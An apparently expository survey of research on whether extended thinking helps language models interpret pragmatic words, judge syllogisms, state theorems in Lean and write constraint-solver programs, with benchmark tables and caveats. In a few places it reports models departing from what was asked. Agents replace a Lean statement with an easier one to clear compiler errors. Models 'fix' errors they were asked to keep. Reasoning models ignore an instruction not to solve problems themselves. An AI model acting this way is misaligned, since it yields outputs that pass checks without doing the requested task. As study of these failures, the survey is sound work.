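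### Where in the trace the reading changes

Kou and colleagues also cut models' traces at various points and had the models answer from what was left, as Ballon and colleagues did with science questions. With no trace, Qwen3-8B chose the everyday reading of "some" 35.8% of the time. This rose to 52.0% with the first 128 tokens of its trace and fell to 1.1% with the full trace.

Setting a thinking budget in advance gave the same pattern. Compared with no thinking, a budget of 128 tokens raised the model's use of the everyday reading by 37 points, 512 tokens raised it by 5, and 1,024 tokens lowered it by 22. An experiment that tested only one budget could therefore show thinking making this model less strict or more strict, depending on the budget.

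In 67% of its traces for "some", Qwen3-8B gave the everyday answer when its thinking was cut off early and the strict answer when it finished. The paper's title, *Entertain, then Cancel*, refers to this pattern. The percentage is on the high side because a trace needed only one everyday answer across up to eight cuts. Qwen3-32B didn't show the early rise in everyday answers. It moved towards the strict reading from the start, by 17 points after 128 tokens and 57 by the end.

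One published trace shows how the reading of "some" can change. The model is asked whether "Some elephants are mammals" is a good way to describe the facts. It first recalls that all elephants are mammals, then reasons that "some" means at least one, so the sentence is still true. No particular word seems to trigger the change. Terms such as "technically" came before it in only about a fifth of the traces where the reading changed, and they were at least as common in traces where it didn't.

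The opening of the thinking trace also affects which reading the model chooses. When the researchers began Qwen3-32B's trace with a sentence about what the speaker intends to convey, it chose the everyday reading of "some" 29.5% of the time, up from 15.4%. Opening sentences of the same length about careful reasoning or strict entailment didn't raise the figure. For Qwen3.5-9B, the sentence about intent raised it from 1.3% to 44.9%, slightly above its level without thinking. So longer thinking doesn't have to lead to a strict reading, and a user may be able to steer it.

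Step-by-step reasoning in the visible answer had a weaker effect than extended thinking. When Qwen3-32B was prompted to reason step by step with thinking off, it still chose the everyday reading of "some" 46% of the time.

Comparing a model with thinking on and off can also miss a shift that happened during training. OLMo-3 is an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions. With thinking off, its rate of everyday readings of "some" fell from 76% to 40% after training on reasoning traces. In the final version, turning thinking on lowered the rate by less than 3 more percentage points.

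### Metaphors and unstated assumptions

Thinking made Qwen3-8B better at understanding speakers in other ways. Its accuracy rose from 78.5% to 89.3% on metaphors and by 22 percentage points on presuppositions, which are things a sentence takes for granted. For example, "Ann has stopped smoking" presupposes that she used to smoke. Accuracy also rose by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers, such as "I've been so bored at work" in reply to a question about wanting a new challenge.

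Kou and colleagues explain the difference with an older theory from linguistics, in which listeners take "some" to mean "some but not all" by default, then cancel that reading after checking what the words strictly mean. By contrast, they have to work out a metaphor or an indirect answer from the context. Extra reasoning would then remove the first kind of inference and help with the second. The results for "some" and "or" fit this account well, but one preregistered prediction failed. Qwen3-14B showed no change when the researchers averaged over a broader set of implicatures.

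### "All unicorns" and modern logic

"All" raises a different problem, which divides traditional logic from modern logic. Consider this syllogism:

- All hairy animals are mammals.
- All unicorns are hairy animals.
- Therefore, some unicorns are mammals.

Traditional logic, which goes back to Aristotle, accepts it. "All unicorns are hairy animals" is taken there to imply that there are unicorns, an assumption known as existential import. Modern logic translates the same premise as

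∀x(Unicorn(x) → HairyAnimal(x))

This formula is true in a world without unicorns, because nothing in that world could make it false. The conclusion, ∃x(Unicorn(x) ∧ Mammal(x)), is false there, so the argument is invalid. Adding the premise "Unicorns exist" makes it valid again.

Traditional logic recognizes 24 valid forms of syllogism. Modern logic accepts 15 of them and rejects the other nine because they assume that the things they describe exist. In *A Syllogistic Probe*, Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026) built 9,600 syllogisms from the 24 forms, in English and Chinese, half of them about things that don't exist. They used a plain prompt and one that first asked the model whether any of the terms referred to nothing.

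The table shows how often four Qwen3 models rejected the nine disputed forms, in English and for things that do exist.

| Model | Plain prompt, thinking off | Plain prompt, thinking on | Prompt about empty terms, off | Prompt about empty terms, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26% | 36% | 18% | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20% | 66% | 29% | 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18% | 40% | 28% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13% | 33% | 23% | 59% |

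With thinking on, all four models moved towards modern logic under both prompts. On the plain prompt, thinking also raised their acceptance of the 15 undisputed forms from between 89% and 98% to almost 100%, so they weren't simply rejecting more arguments.

It is less clear that the models followed traditional logic when they answered without thinking. Every syllogism in the dataset is valid by traditional standards, so a model that always answers "valid" scores 100% on traditional logic. Qwen3-0.6B nearly always did so on the prompt about empty terms. The low rejection rates without thinking could reflect an assumption that the subject exists, or just a tendency to answer "valid". Including arguments that are invalid under both systems would help distinguish these explanations.

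Zang and colleagues attribute the shift to reinforcement learning, but this fits poorly with their finding that thinking changed Qwen3-8B far more than Qwen3-32B. As Kou and colleagues point out, Alibaba put only the Qwen3 models larger than 14B through the full reinforcement learning process, and trained the rest largely by having them imitate larger models.

A reasoning trace isn't enough to produce the shift either. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which always thinks, accepted about 95% of the English syllogisms about existing things, although thinking made the same model 50 points stricter on "some" in Kou and colleagues' test. A model can apparently learn to treat one word as a logician would without doing the same for another. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning also did little. With that prompt and thinking off, Qwen3-8B rejected 32% of the disputed forms.

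One pair of models showed the opposite pattern. On the plain prompt, Qwen3-30B-A3B's Instruct version rejected 65% of the disputed forms, while its Thinking version rejected only 40%. Zang and colleagues suggest that long reasoning traces can bring back traditional assumptions in a model that is close to abandoning them. The two versions' separate training could also explain the difference.

### Choosing a reading for a formula

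A strict reading is right when the task asks for strict logic, as in most textbook exercises, but wrong when the speaker meant more than the words strictly say. If a set menu offers "soup or salad" and the formula is Soup ∨ Salad, a solver may return a meal with both, although the menu means only one.

The everyday formula always implies the strict one, so a premise that is too strict adds nothing false. But it leaves out information, and the solver may fail to prove something that the speaker's words support. A premise with an unintended "not all" can do more damage. If every student passed, the everyday translation of "Some students passed" lets the solver prove that somebody failed. For a conclusion, the strict version is riskier, because it is easier to prove and may claim less than the speaker meant.

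The right reading of "all" also depends on the task. The syllogism contest that Kartáč and colleagues entered used traditional logic for its answer key, but their theorem prover used modern logic, so they had to add a statement such as "some A is B" for each "all A are B". Without it, the prover would have rejected some arguments that were valid under the answer key, even if every sentence had been translated correctly by modern standards. A model that reads "all" in the modern way would lose points on those arguments even if it reasoned correctly.

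Thinking probably changes the formulas a model writes less than it changes the model's answers about what a speaker meant. Asking for first-order logic already implies a strict reading, and textbooks almost always translate "some" as a plain ∃, so models may write the strict formula even with thinking off. I expect a larger effect for "or", where conventions are less settled, and for informal text such as rules or requirements.

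The Qwen3 translation experiment, in which thinking left average accuracy unchanged, would have missed part of that effect because it excluded FOLIO sentences whose reference formulas use an exclusive "or".

A direct test would give a model ambiguous sentences with thinking on and off and count how often it writes each formula. Solvers could do the counting, which would avoid a problem in Kou and colleagues' study, where language-model raters couldn't reliably classify the readings in free-form answers. Until someone runs such a test, users who need a particular reading can state it in the prompt, for example that "or" excludes "both".

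## Stating definitions and theorems in Lean

Thinking helps models translate a logic textbook into Lean, but usually only slightly. On LCS-Bench, a June 2026 benchmark, thinking raised the pass rates of six models by 0.2 to 7.3 percentage points, and none passed more than 18% of the items with or without it. Most of the larger gains seem to come from code compiling more often rather than from compiled code having the right meaning more often. Models trained to reason specifically about the translation improve more.

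### Code that compiles and says the wrong thing

In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) built LCS-Bench by translating Jean Gallier's textbook *Logic for Computer Science* into Lean with the help of AI agents. One definition in the book lists the rules of a proof system for first-order logic. One of these rules, ∀:right, lets you prove something about everyone by proving it about an arbitrary person y. An agent left the rule's two side conditions out of the Lean translation.

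One condition ensures that y really is arbitrary, by requiring that no assumption mentions y. Without it, the system allows this step, where ⊢ separates the assumptions from the conclusion:

from Tall(y) ⊢ Tall(y), conclude Tall(y) ⊢ ∀x Tall(x)

The first half is trivial, but the second half means that if y is tall, everyone is. The other condition prevents a quantifier inside the formula from capturing y. Without it, the system can go from ∀y AsTallAs(y, y), "everyone is as tall as themselves", to ∀x∀y AsTallAs(x, y), "everyone is as tall as everyone else".

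Lean accepted the faulty rule because it is a well-formed definition, though of a different and useless proof system. The agent missed the condition that y must be arbitrary because it comes at the end of a long definition. The mistake surfaced only when an agent tried to prove a later theorem and kept failing on the cases that involve this rule. The agent couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong, and a human expert had to trace the failures to the faulty rule.

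Single theorems can go wrong in the same way. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of a continuous function on a compact set (such as a closed interval), which always reaches a maximum. In Lean the theorem might look like this:

```
theorem attains_max (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (compact : IsCompact K) (nonempty : K.Nonempty)
    (cont : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by sorry
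```

The statement still compiles without the `nonempty` condition, but it is false because an empty set has no point at which f could reach a maximum. If the quantifiers are swapped, so that the last line begins `∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K`, the statement is true but trivial, because x can be y itself. In the same paper's pilot study, 19% of a leading system's translations of graduate-level analysis had errors of meaning.

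Other errors come from Lean's conventions. For example, Lean computes 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers. *FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors that the compiler misses into 28 types.

### Comparing two Lean statements

Two statements can mean different things even if Lean can prove that each implies the other. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational". Lean's library contains proofs of both, so each implies the other, although they are unrelated. Testing for equivalence this way therefore accepts far too many pairs, and a stronger prover lets more unrelated pairs pass.

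BEq (bidirectional extended definitional equivalence) therefore restricts how two statements can be proved equivalent. It assumes one statement, tries to derive the other using a short list of tactics, and checks that the proof mentions the assumption. It then does the same in the other direction. BEq originally used a language model for part of this search. A later version, BEq+, uses fixed strategies instead, so it always gives the same result for the same pair of statements.

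BEq+ can reject equivalent statements and accept non-equivalent ones. Li and colleagues tested it on ProofNetVerif, a set of pairs of Lean statements with human labels, some of which they corrected. BEq+ recognized only 61.8% of the equivalent pairs, and 95.8% of the pairs it accepted were equivalent. On 100 non-equivalent pairs chosen to be difficult, it accepted 54. Such errors can happen because a proof can mention an assumption without needing it, and some tactics can prove the goal from the library alone. Li and colleagues' own checker inspects how each proof uses the assumption. It accepted no non-equivalent pairs in either test, but it missed about a third of the equivalent pairs in ProofNetVerif.

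Feng and colleagues needed a different checker because BEq+ compares only theorem statements, and much of their textbook consists of definitions. Their checker first tests whether two expressions are definitionally equal, meaning that they become the same when Lean unfolds every definition and computes as far as it can. This test alone would be too strict. Li and colleagues point out that swapping x + y for y + x in an equation makes it fail, although it recognizes 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 = 2 as the same statement. For theorems and ordinary definitions, the LCS-Bench checker therefore also tries `grind`, an automated tactic that can prove two expressions equal. The checker accepts both n + n and 2 * n as definitions of doubling.

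This second chance doesn't apply to the rules of a proof system, which must have the same names as the reference rules and be definitionally equal to them. A rule with its two premises in the opposite order would presumably fail, even though it permits the same proofs.

Feng and colleagues compared the LCS-Bench checker with BEq+ on 19,072 theorem statements, and the two agreed on 90.9%. The LCS-Bench checker accepted 1,036 statements that BEq+ rejected and rejected 708 that BEq+ accepted. Counting a statement as correct if either checker accepted it would raise the average pass rate by only 0.4 points. But both compare each statement with the same single reference, so they could both reject the same valid alternative. Feng and colleagues therefore call their scores conservative.

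The reference can also be wrong, as it often was in FOLIO. In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written Lean statements in miniF2F and 38.5% of those in ProofNet.

### Six models with thinking on and off

LCS-Bench has 327 items, each a definition, theorem, example or similar passage from the book. For each item, a model gets the passage, the Lean code the passage depends on, and a template that names everything the model has to define or state. The template makes most of the vocabulary choices for the model, as the supplied predicates do in Brunello and colleagues' experiments. An item contains 6.5 Lean declarations on average, and it passes only if all of them match the reference.

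Feng and colleagues tested 17 models in up to three modes: direct (with thinking off), thinking and agentic. In agentic mode, the model had up to 20 turns in which it could edit its file and run Lean on it. They ran each test three times, with one exception in agentic mode. Six models took the test both directly and with thinking:

| Model | Direct | Thinking | Gain (points) | Direct, at least one of three runs |
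|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% | 17.9% | +2.9 | 18.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.8% | 17.6% | +0.8 | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.4% | 16.3% | +0.9 | 18.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.3% | 17.6% | +7.3 | 15.9% |
| GLM-5 | 13.9% | 14.1% | +0.2 | 16.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 9.0% | 10.7% | +1.7 | 14.1% |

All six models improved, by an average of 2.3 points, but only GLM-5.2's gain is clearly more than chance. Sonnet's 2.9-point gain is nine or ten items per run. If thinking changed the result on 10% of the items, the standard error from the choice of items would be about 1.7 points. The paper's error bars are smaller because they cover only the variation between runs.

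In the direct mode, a model can still write out some reasoning before its answer, because the scoring program takes the last block of Lean code in the reply. Writing the code also lets the model work in steps, especially in items with many declarations.

For every model except GLM-5.2, three direct attempts solved at least as many items as one attempt with thinking. Someone translating a new textbook couldn't benefit from this, because they would have no reference to show which of the three attempts was right.

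The scoring also gives no credit for partial progress, such as correcting one of two mistakes in an item. The checker accepted 62% of the individual theorem statements in the comparison with BEq+, but no model in any mode passed more than 20.3% of whole items. Feng and colleagues pooled the thinking and agentic runs of ten models and found that 207 of the 327 items were not solved by any of them. If the checker would reject almost any answer to some of these items except the reference answer, the scores can't show a benefit from thinking on those items.

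### More code that compiles

A higher pass rate can come from more outputs that compile, from a larger share of compiled outputs with the right meaning, or from both. Dividing the pass rate by the compile rate helps to tell these apart. The last two columns here are calculations from the paper's results, not figures that it reports:

| Model | Compiled, direct | Compiled, thinking | Right if compiled, direct | Right if compiled, thinking |
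|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.4% | 66.9% | 26% | 27% |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.8% | 70.2% | 25% | 25% |
| GLM-5 | 41.0% | 40.2% | 34% | 35% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.6% | 37.6% | 24% | 28% |

Thinking made GLM-5.2's code compile far more often, but about a quarter of the compiled outputs were correct both with and without thinking. If that share had stayed exactly the same, the higher compile rate alone would have raised the pass rate by 7.0 points, almost all of the actual 7.3-point gain. For Sonnet, the same calculation gives 2.5 of 2.9 points. Only Kimi K2.5 differed. Its compile rate stayed the same, and its whole gain came from more of the compiled outputs having the right meaning, though this amounted to only five or six items per run.

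These shares may understate how much thinking improves the meaning of translations, since the items that compile only with thinking are probably harder. Suppose thinking did not improve meaning, and only 15% of GLM-5.2's newly compiled outputs were right, because they came from harder items. The overall share would then have fallen from 25% to 21%. It stayed at 25%, so thinking may have improved the meaning of some translations. A better test would count how many of the items that compile in both modes go from wrong to right with thinking.

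The gap between Lean code that compiles and Lean code that has the right meaning is even clearer when models have access to the compiler. In agentic mode, 98.5% of Sonnet's outputs compiled, 32 percentage points more than with thinking alone, but its pass rate rose only from 17.9% to 18.0%. Opus 4.6's pass rate rose more, from 17.6% to 20.1%.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Beyond Compilation*, using a different measure of meaning. They had eight systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks, with no reference translations to compare against. A translation counted as correct if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both rated its faithfulness at 9 or 10 out of 10. For an agent based on GPT-5.2, 87.2% of the translations compiled, but only 57.7% met the full criterion. Three human reviewers checked the 67 translations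 that compiled but did not meet the criterion, and a majority judged 54 wrong.

The researchers then tested every combination of the agent's tools. Feedback from Lean accounted for most of the increase in the compile rate, but nearly half of the additional translations that compiled did not preserve the original meaning. An agent that receives only error messages can remove them by replacing the statement with one that is easier to write.

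Whether such feedback also helps with meaning seems to depend on how many outputs initially failed to compile. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) compared revising DeepSeek-V4-Flash's drafts with and without the prover's feedback.

| Test | Prover feedback | Accepted by Lean | Accepted and faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | no | 82.1% | 77.1% |
| miniF2F | yes | 95.9% | 75.0% |
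| ProofNet | no | 56.8% | 50.9% |
| ProofNet | yes | 86.3% | 72.0% |

On ProofNet, where many drafts failed, the feedback raised both scores. On miniF2F, it raised acceptance, but the score for meaning fell by 2 points. That drop is weak evidence that the feedback did harm, because the two methods differ in other ways and a language model judged the meaning. Xu and colleagues also prove that revision in their system can spoil a correct translation only if some check wrongly rejects it first. A model that rechecks its own draft while thinking could also wrongly reject a correct translation.

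### Irrelevant code in the prompt

In one version of the test, Feng and colleagues added Lean code that was related to the item but not needed for it. This increased the average amount of Lean code in the prompt from 359 lines to 1,383. Four of the six models took this version both ways, in a single run per mode:

| Model | Passed, direct | Passed, thinking | Compiled, direct | Compiled, thinking |
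|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.1% | 16.2% | 64.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.8% | 15.6% | 55.4% | 67.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7.0% | 11.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| GLM-5 | 10.7% | 4.3% | 36.4% | 18.7% |

Three models again did better with thinking. The two Claude models again improved almost entirely because more of their outputs compiled. Between 21% and 23% of their compiled outputs were right, with or without thinking.

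GLM-5 went from 35 solved items to 14. Even if the two runs had no solved item in common, chance would produce a split this uneven only about once in 250 tries. But a single run can't rule out a technical problem, and the halved compile rate suggests one. GLM-5's trace and answer shared a limit of 32,768 tokens, so longer prompts may have led to longer traces that left no room for the code. This is only a guess, since Kimi K2.5 had the same limit and improved.

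Another odd result is a reason to be cautious about this version of the test. With thinking on, 22.9% of MiniMax-M2.5's outputs compiled when the irrelevant code was absent and 40.4% when it was present. Irrelevant code is unlikely to help a model write valid Lean, so something else about the runs probably differed.

### Is more computation a dead end?

Feng and colleagues conclude that "scaling test-time compute alone is not a viable path" to autoformalization. Their evidence is that wrong answers had longer traces than right ones and that the stronger models used fewer thinking tokens than the weaker ones. For Opus 4.6, the typical trace for a wrong answer was four to six times as long as for a right one.

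Neither observation shows what happens when a model thinks more. The first is confounded by difficulty, because hard items lead to both long traces and mistakes, as in the mathematics tests discussed earlier. The second compares different models. The paper's comparison of direct and thinking modes is better evidence, and every model did better in thinking mode. The agentic mode, which also uses extra computation, raised Kimi K2.5's score from 10.7% to 14.3%.

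None of the six models got above 18% on its own with the amount of thinking it used. Each model had only one thinking setting, so the experiment can't show whether more thinking would help.

### Solving the problem instead of stating it

A model trained to find answers may start solving a problem when it should be translating it. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *StepFun-Formalizer*, give the example of a customer who needs at least 550 donuts, which come in dozens at $7.49 each. The task is to state in Lean that the lowest possible price is $344.54. A good translation says that this is the least element of the set of possible prices:

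```
theorem donuts : IsLeast {price : ℝ | ∃ dozens : ℕ,
    12 * dozens ≥ 550 ∧ price = 7.49 * dozens} 344.54 := by sorry
```

Claude 4, with thinking on, instead divided 550 by 12, rounded up to 46 dozen and wrote a theorem that this calculation gives 344.54. The code didn't compile because it used a function that doesn't exist. Even with that fixed, the theorem would state only that 46 × 7.49 = 344.54, not that this is the lowest possible price.

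Sometimes the translator does need the answer. Turning "What are the real roots of x² − 4x?" into a theorem about the set of roots requires the answer, {0, 4}. Sivakumar, Borchert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conjecturing* that many benchmarks give the model the answer, which makes translation look easier than it is.

A model translating a problem without being given the answer may guess one. Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026) found in *SAGE* that when a model translated Omni-MATH problems in a single step, it wrote its own answer into the statement 70.9% of the time. If the guess is wrong, the theorem is false even if the rest of the translation is perfect. Their system, which splits the work into stages and checks the meaning of each draft, reduced the rate to 2.7%. When no solution is given, the system states that an object with the required property exists and leaves the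 prover to find it. However, a prover can sometimes prove such a statement without finding anything useful.

Models also tend to correct errors in proofs that they should translate as written. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) changed single numbers, symbols or steps in informal proofs, for example replacing 2x = 14 with a false 2x = 16. A faithful translation would keep the error so that Lean could catch it, but the seven models they tested often restored the original.

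### Guided reasoning with LEAN-FIRE

Sivakumar and colleagues tried to direct a model's reasoning towards translation with a method called LEAN-FIRE. A language model first breaks the problem down in ordinary language, without writing code or stating the answer. It then adds a note on how to express each step in Lean, and the translating model gets all of this in its prompt, along with worked examples. The researchers tested the method on 457 problems with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. These are the results for one attempt with the answer withheld:

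| Model | Method | Compiled | Equivalent (BEq+) | Approved by a language model | Contained the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | plain prompt | 24.3% | 0.2% | 3.5% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | LEAN-FIRE | 28.0% | 1.3% | 4.6% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | plain prompt | 33.3% | 2.6% | 5.3% | 30.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | LEAN-FIRE | 42.9% | 2.6% | 6.1% | 44.6% |

DeepSeek-V3.1's compile rate rose by almost 10 points, but BEq+ accepted 12 problems with each method. GPT-4.1 went from one accepted problem to six. With ten attempts per problem, LEAN-FIRE lowered both models' BEq+ scores by about 1.3 points. BEq+ rejects many valid translations, so the true success rates are probably higher. The pattern still resembles the one in LCS-Bench, with a larger gain in code that compiles than in code with the correct meaning.

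The models included the right answer much more often with LEAN-FIRE, but the worked examples probably caused most of the improvement. Without them, GPT-4.1 included the right answer in only 28.9% of cases and DeepSeek-V3.1 in only 35.0%. LEAN-FIRE also adds text from outside the model to the prompt, so it doesn't test a thinking mode.

These errors can be hard to spot. One Putnam problem asks for a determinant whose value, apart from its sign, is 1/((n−1)! · n!), but the model put the last factorial sign outside the bracket and wrote 1/((n−1)! · n)!. The two expressions agree for n = 1 and n = 2, but for n = 3 the correct value is 1/12 and the model's is 1/720. The model's statement compiled and passed the language-model judge, but it failed BEq+.

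### Training models to reason about the translation

To address models' tendency to solve problems, Wu and colleagues trained them on reasoning traces that follow a template: restate the problem, describe its logical structure, list the mathematical objects, anticipate difficulties in Lean, and match each object to Lean code. They trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with a strict form of BEq.

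| Training | ProverBench, 1 attempt | ProverBench, 16 attempts | CombiBench, 1 attempt | CombiBench, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces that follow the template | 25.1% | 37.9% | 5.2% | 11.0% |
| Claude 4's own traces | 21.8% | 33.3% | 4.8% | 10.0% |
| No reasoning traces | 21.8% | 25.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% |

With one attempt, the template gained 3.3 points on ProverBench, or about six of its 174 problems, and nothing on CombiBench. With 16 attempts, it gained 12.6 points on ProverBench and 5 on CombiBench over the version without traces. Users without a reference translation would see only the one-attempt gain. When DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved theorems, reasoning also helped more with many attempts.

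With a single attempt, Claude 4's own traces were no better than no traces. With 16 attempts, they improved results by 8 points on ProverBench and 4 on CombiBench, which was less than the improvement from traces that follow the template. Wu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to Claude's tendency to solve the problem. The experiment changes both the training and the trace, so it can't separate the benefit of having learned to reason from the benefit of writing the reasoning out.

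Chen and colleagues trained a model, ReForm, to look for errors of meaning. ReForm writes a Lean statement, criticizes it, and writes a new version if it finds a problem, all within one reply. During training, the researchers rewarded accurate criticism as well as correct final statements. They also trained a one-pass model on the same data. This table gives the share of statements that compiled and had the right meaning, according to a language-model judge, for models with 8 billion parameters:

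| Test | One pass | ReForm without reinforcement learning | ReForm |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 82.7% | 85.2% | 87.7% |
| ProofNet | 59.1% | 62.3% | 65.6% |
| PutnamBench | 40.8% | 49.4% | 57.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 30.0% | 46.7% |

The gain grows with the difficulty of the test, from 5 points on miniF2F to 16.5 on PutnamBench and 30 on AIME, although AIME has only 30 problems. If the one-pass model didn't go through reinforcement learning, the middle column is the fairer comparison, and the gain there is about half as large.

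ReForm also improves the meaning of statements more than their ability to compile, unlike the gains on LCS-Bench. On average over the four tests, 77.3% of statements from Goedel-Formalizer-V2, the strongest earlier model of the same size, compiled, and 49.5% also had the right meaning. For ReForm, the figures were 85.5% and 64.3%. Among statements that compiled, the share with the right meaning was 64% for the older model and 75% for ReForm. The two models also differ in their training data, so self-criticism may not explain the whole difference.

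The judge has two weaknesses. It agreed with experts on 82.9% of a separate set of 859 statements, and the same model had graded ReForm's criticism during training, so ReForm may have learned to match its judgments. But people who checked ReForm's translations for Chen and colleagues judged 86.1% correct on miniF2F and 69.4% on ProofNet, close to the automatic scores.

### Models that outgrow their judges

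Current models are much better at stating single theorems than the models in most of these experiments. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on their 227 textbook statements, with one attempt and no tools. With GPT-5.2 as the only judge, each got 83% right, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2.

Even 83% is probably too low. The judge rejected 54 of the two models' compiled translations, but a closer review found translation errors in only four of them. Opus 5.5 took part in that review, which included its own work. However, it had access to Lean, and the same procedure had agreed well with human reviewers on earlier translations. The judge also gave different grades to the two translations in each of nine pairs that Lean proved equivalent.

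Neither model can turn thinking off, so their scores don't show how much of the improvement comes from thinking. High and low effort could be compared, but the judge now makes more errors than the models do, so the scores might not reflect a real gain from extra thinking. Zhang and colleagues' statements are also single theorems that rely on Lean's existing library. LCS-Bench tasks require whole groups of definitions that build a theory from scratch, but none of the newest models has a published result on it with thinking both on and off.

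## Writing constraint programs for solvers

No published experiment seems to have compared how well a model writes constraint solver programs with thinking on and off while keeping everything else the same. The closest evidence comes from studies of reasoning models' traces. These models spend about a quarter of their reasoning solving the problem themselves, which the solver is supposed to do. Removing this part doesn't lower accuracy, but that doesn't show what would happen if thinking were turned off entirely.

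### Three people and three chairs

Ann, Bob and Cy have to sit in chairs 1 to 3, numbered from left to right. Ann must sit to the left of Bob, and Cy can't have chair 1. This toy problem comes from Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*. A model could write it for the solver Z3 like this:

```
from z3 import *
ann, bob, cy = Ints("ann bob cy")
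s = Solver()
for chair in (ann, bob, cy):
    s.add(chair >= 1, chair <= 3)
s.add(Distinct(ann, bob, cy))
s.add(ann < bob)
s.add(cy != 1)
if s.check() == sat:
    print(s.model())
```

The program names the unknowns (each person's chair), gives their possible values and states the conditions. Z3 supplies the method for finding a solution, so the program contains none. Three people can sit in six orders, and Ann is to the left of Bob in three of them: Ann-Bob-Cy, Ann-Cy-Bob and Cy-Ann-Bob. The last is ruled out because it puts Cy in chair 1, so Z3 prints one of the other two.

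Programs like this are declarative, which means they state the conditions and leave the search to the solver. In ordinary Python, the model would also have to write the search, for example a loop that tries all six orders and stops at the first one that meets the conditions. As the puzzle gets larger, the declarative program grows much more slowly than the search. Fifteen people can sit in about 1.3 trillion orders, but the program needs only a few more names and conditions.

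The solver can't correct a condition the model has misstated. Without the line containing `Distinct`, the solver may put Bob and Cy in the same chair. If the model omits Cy's condition, three solutions remain, and two of them are right, so the program may well pass a test that checks only the printed seating. If the user meant "directly left of" by "left of", the program above may print an order the user didn't want.

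### Writing a program or answering directly

An earlier study by an overlapping team, *Large Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models do better when they write a program than when they solve the problem in text. It used 100 problems from each of four task sets: scheduling a meeting around people's calendars, planning a trip through several cities, planning a day of meetings across a city, and zebra puzzles. Four of the six models were reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B, o3-mini and GPT-5), and two were not (DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen2.5 model for code). Each model answered directly, wrote a Python program, or wrote a program for Z3. The researchers scored the final plan or grid in every case.

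The study's latest version, retitled *A Reality Check*, reports that the reasoning models did worse with a program than with a direct answer in 12 of 16 combinations of model and task set. The other two models did worse with a program in 4 of 8. A February 2026 version describes the two approaches as about equal. Both descriptions can be right, because the count ignores the size of each gap. In the February version, as problems became more complex, accuracy fell later and more gradually with programs than with direct answers.

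These counts are weak evidence that learning to reason improved direct solving more than program writing. Even if the two groups of models didn't differ, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time.

The closest available comparison of modes is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, whose scores Amonkar and colleagues show in charts. As problems grow, models without reasoning training quickly fail to solve them directly, except on calendar scheduling. R1 and the other reasoning models do similarly well whether they solve a problem directly or write a program for a solver, so reasoning seems to matter most when the model has to do the search itself.

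However, R1 and V3 differ in training as well as in whether they write a trace. The researchers also forced replies into a fixed data format where they could. That may have left V3 little room to reason before answering, while R1 still had its trace. If so, the comparison overstates how much reasoning helps.

The researchers read 80 faulty programs by Qwen3 and GPT-5 to find out why the programs gave wrong plans or none. Wrongly stated constraints caused 95% of Qwen3's semantic errors, far more than missing constraints or misuse of the solver. That figure is based on about 40 programs, so the true share could be as low as 83%. Many of the mistakes were small. One program put a meeting at 9:16 instead of 9:18, and another treated a start time as an end time.

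Both models wrote long traces, so thinking doesn't reliably prevent such slips. The solver doesn't catch them either. When a program crashed or found no plan, the researchers sent the message back to the model, up to five times, and this removed most of those failures. But a program with the wrong meeting time runs normally and prints a plan, so the model gets no error message.

### Solving the problem in the trace

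The researchers read 160 of the traces by hand and found that the models often searched for the answer before writing the program. Qwen3 kept to formalizing the problem in fewer than three quarters of its traces, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in fewer than half.

Amonkar and colleagues measured this on a larger scale in the follow-up study, using 2,000 replies from three newer reasoning models on calendar scheduling, meeting planning, zebra puzzles and the block-stacking puzzle BlocksWorld. They counted a paragraph of a trace as solving if it assigned, tested or ruled out values for the unknowns. In the seating problem, "use one whole number for each person's chair" is formalizing, while "Neither Cy nor Bob can have chair 1, so Ann has it" is solving. Another language model labelled the paragraphs and agreed with a human on 103 of 110.

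By this definition, 85% of the traces contained some solving, and 77% reached a complete answer. Solving took up 24% of all reasoning tokens.

| Model | Tokens per trace | Tokens spent on solving | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26,572 | 6,123 | 23% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15,310 | 3,788 | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,892 | 575 | 30% |

The prompts for Python and Z3 included an instruction to write a program that solves the problem "rather than solving it yourself in prose", but the models mostly did not follow it. The prompt for BlocksWorld in a planning language had no such instruction, yet solving the problem directly was least common there, appearing in 51% of traces.

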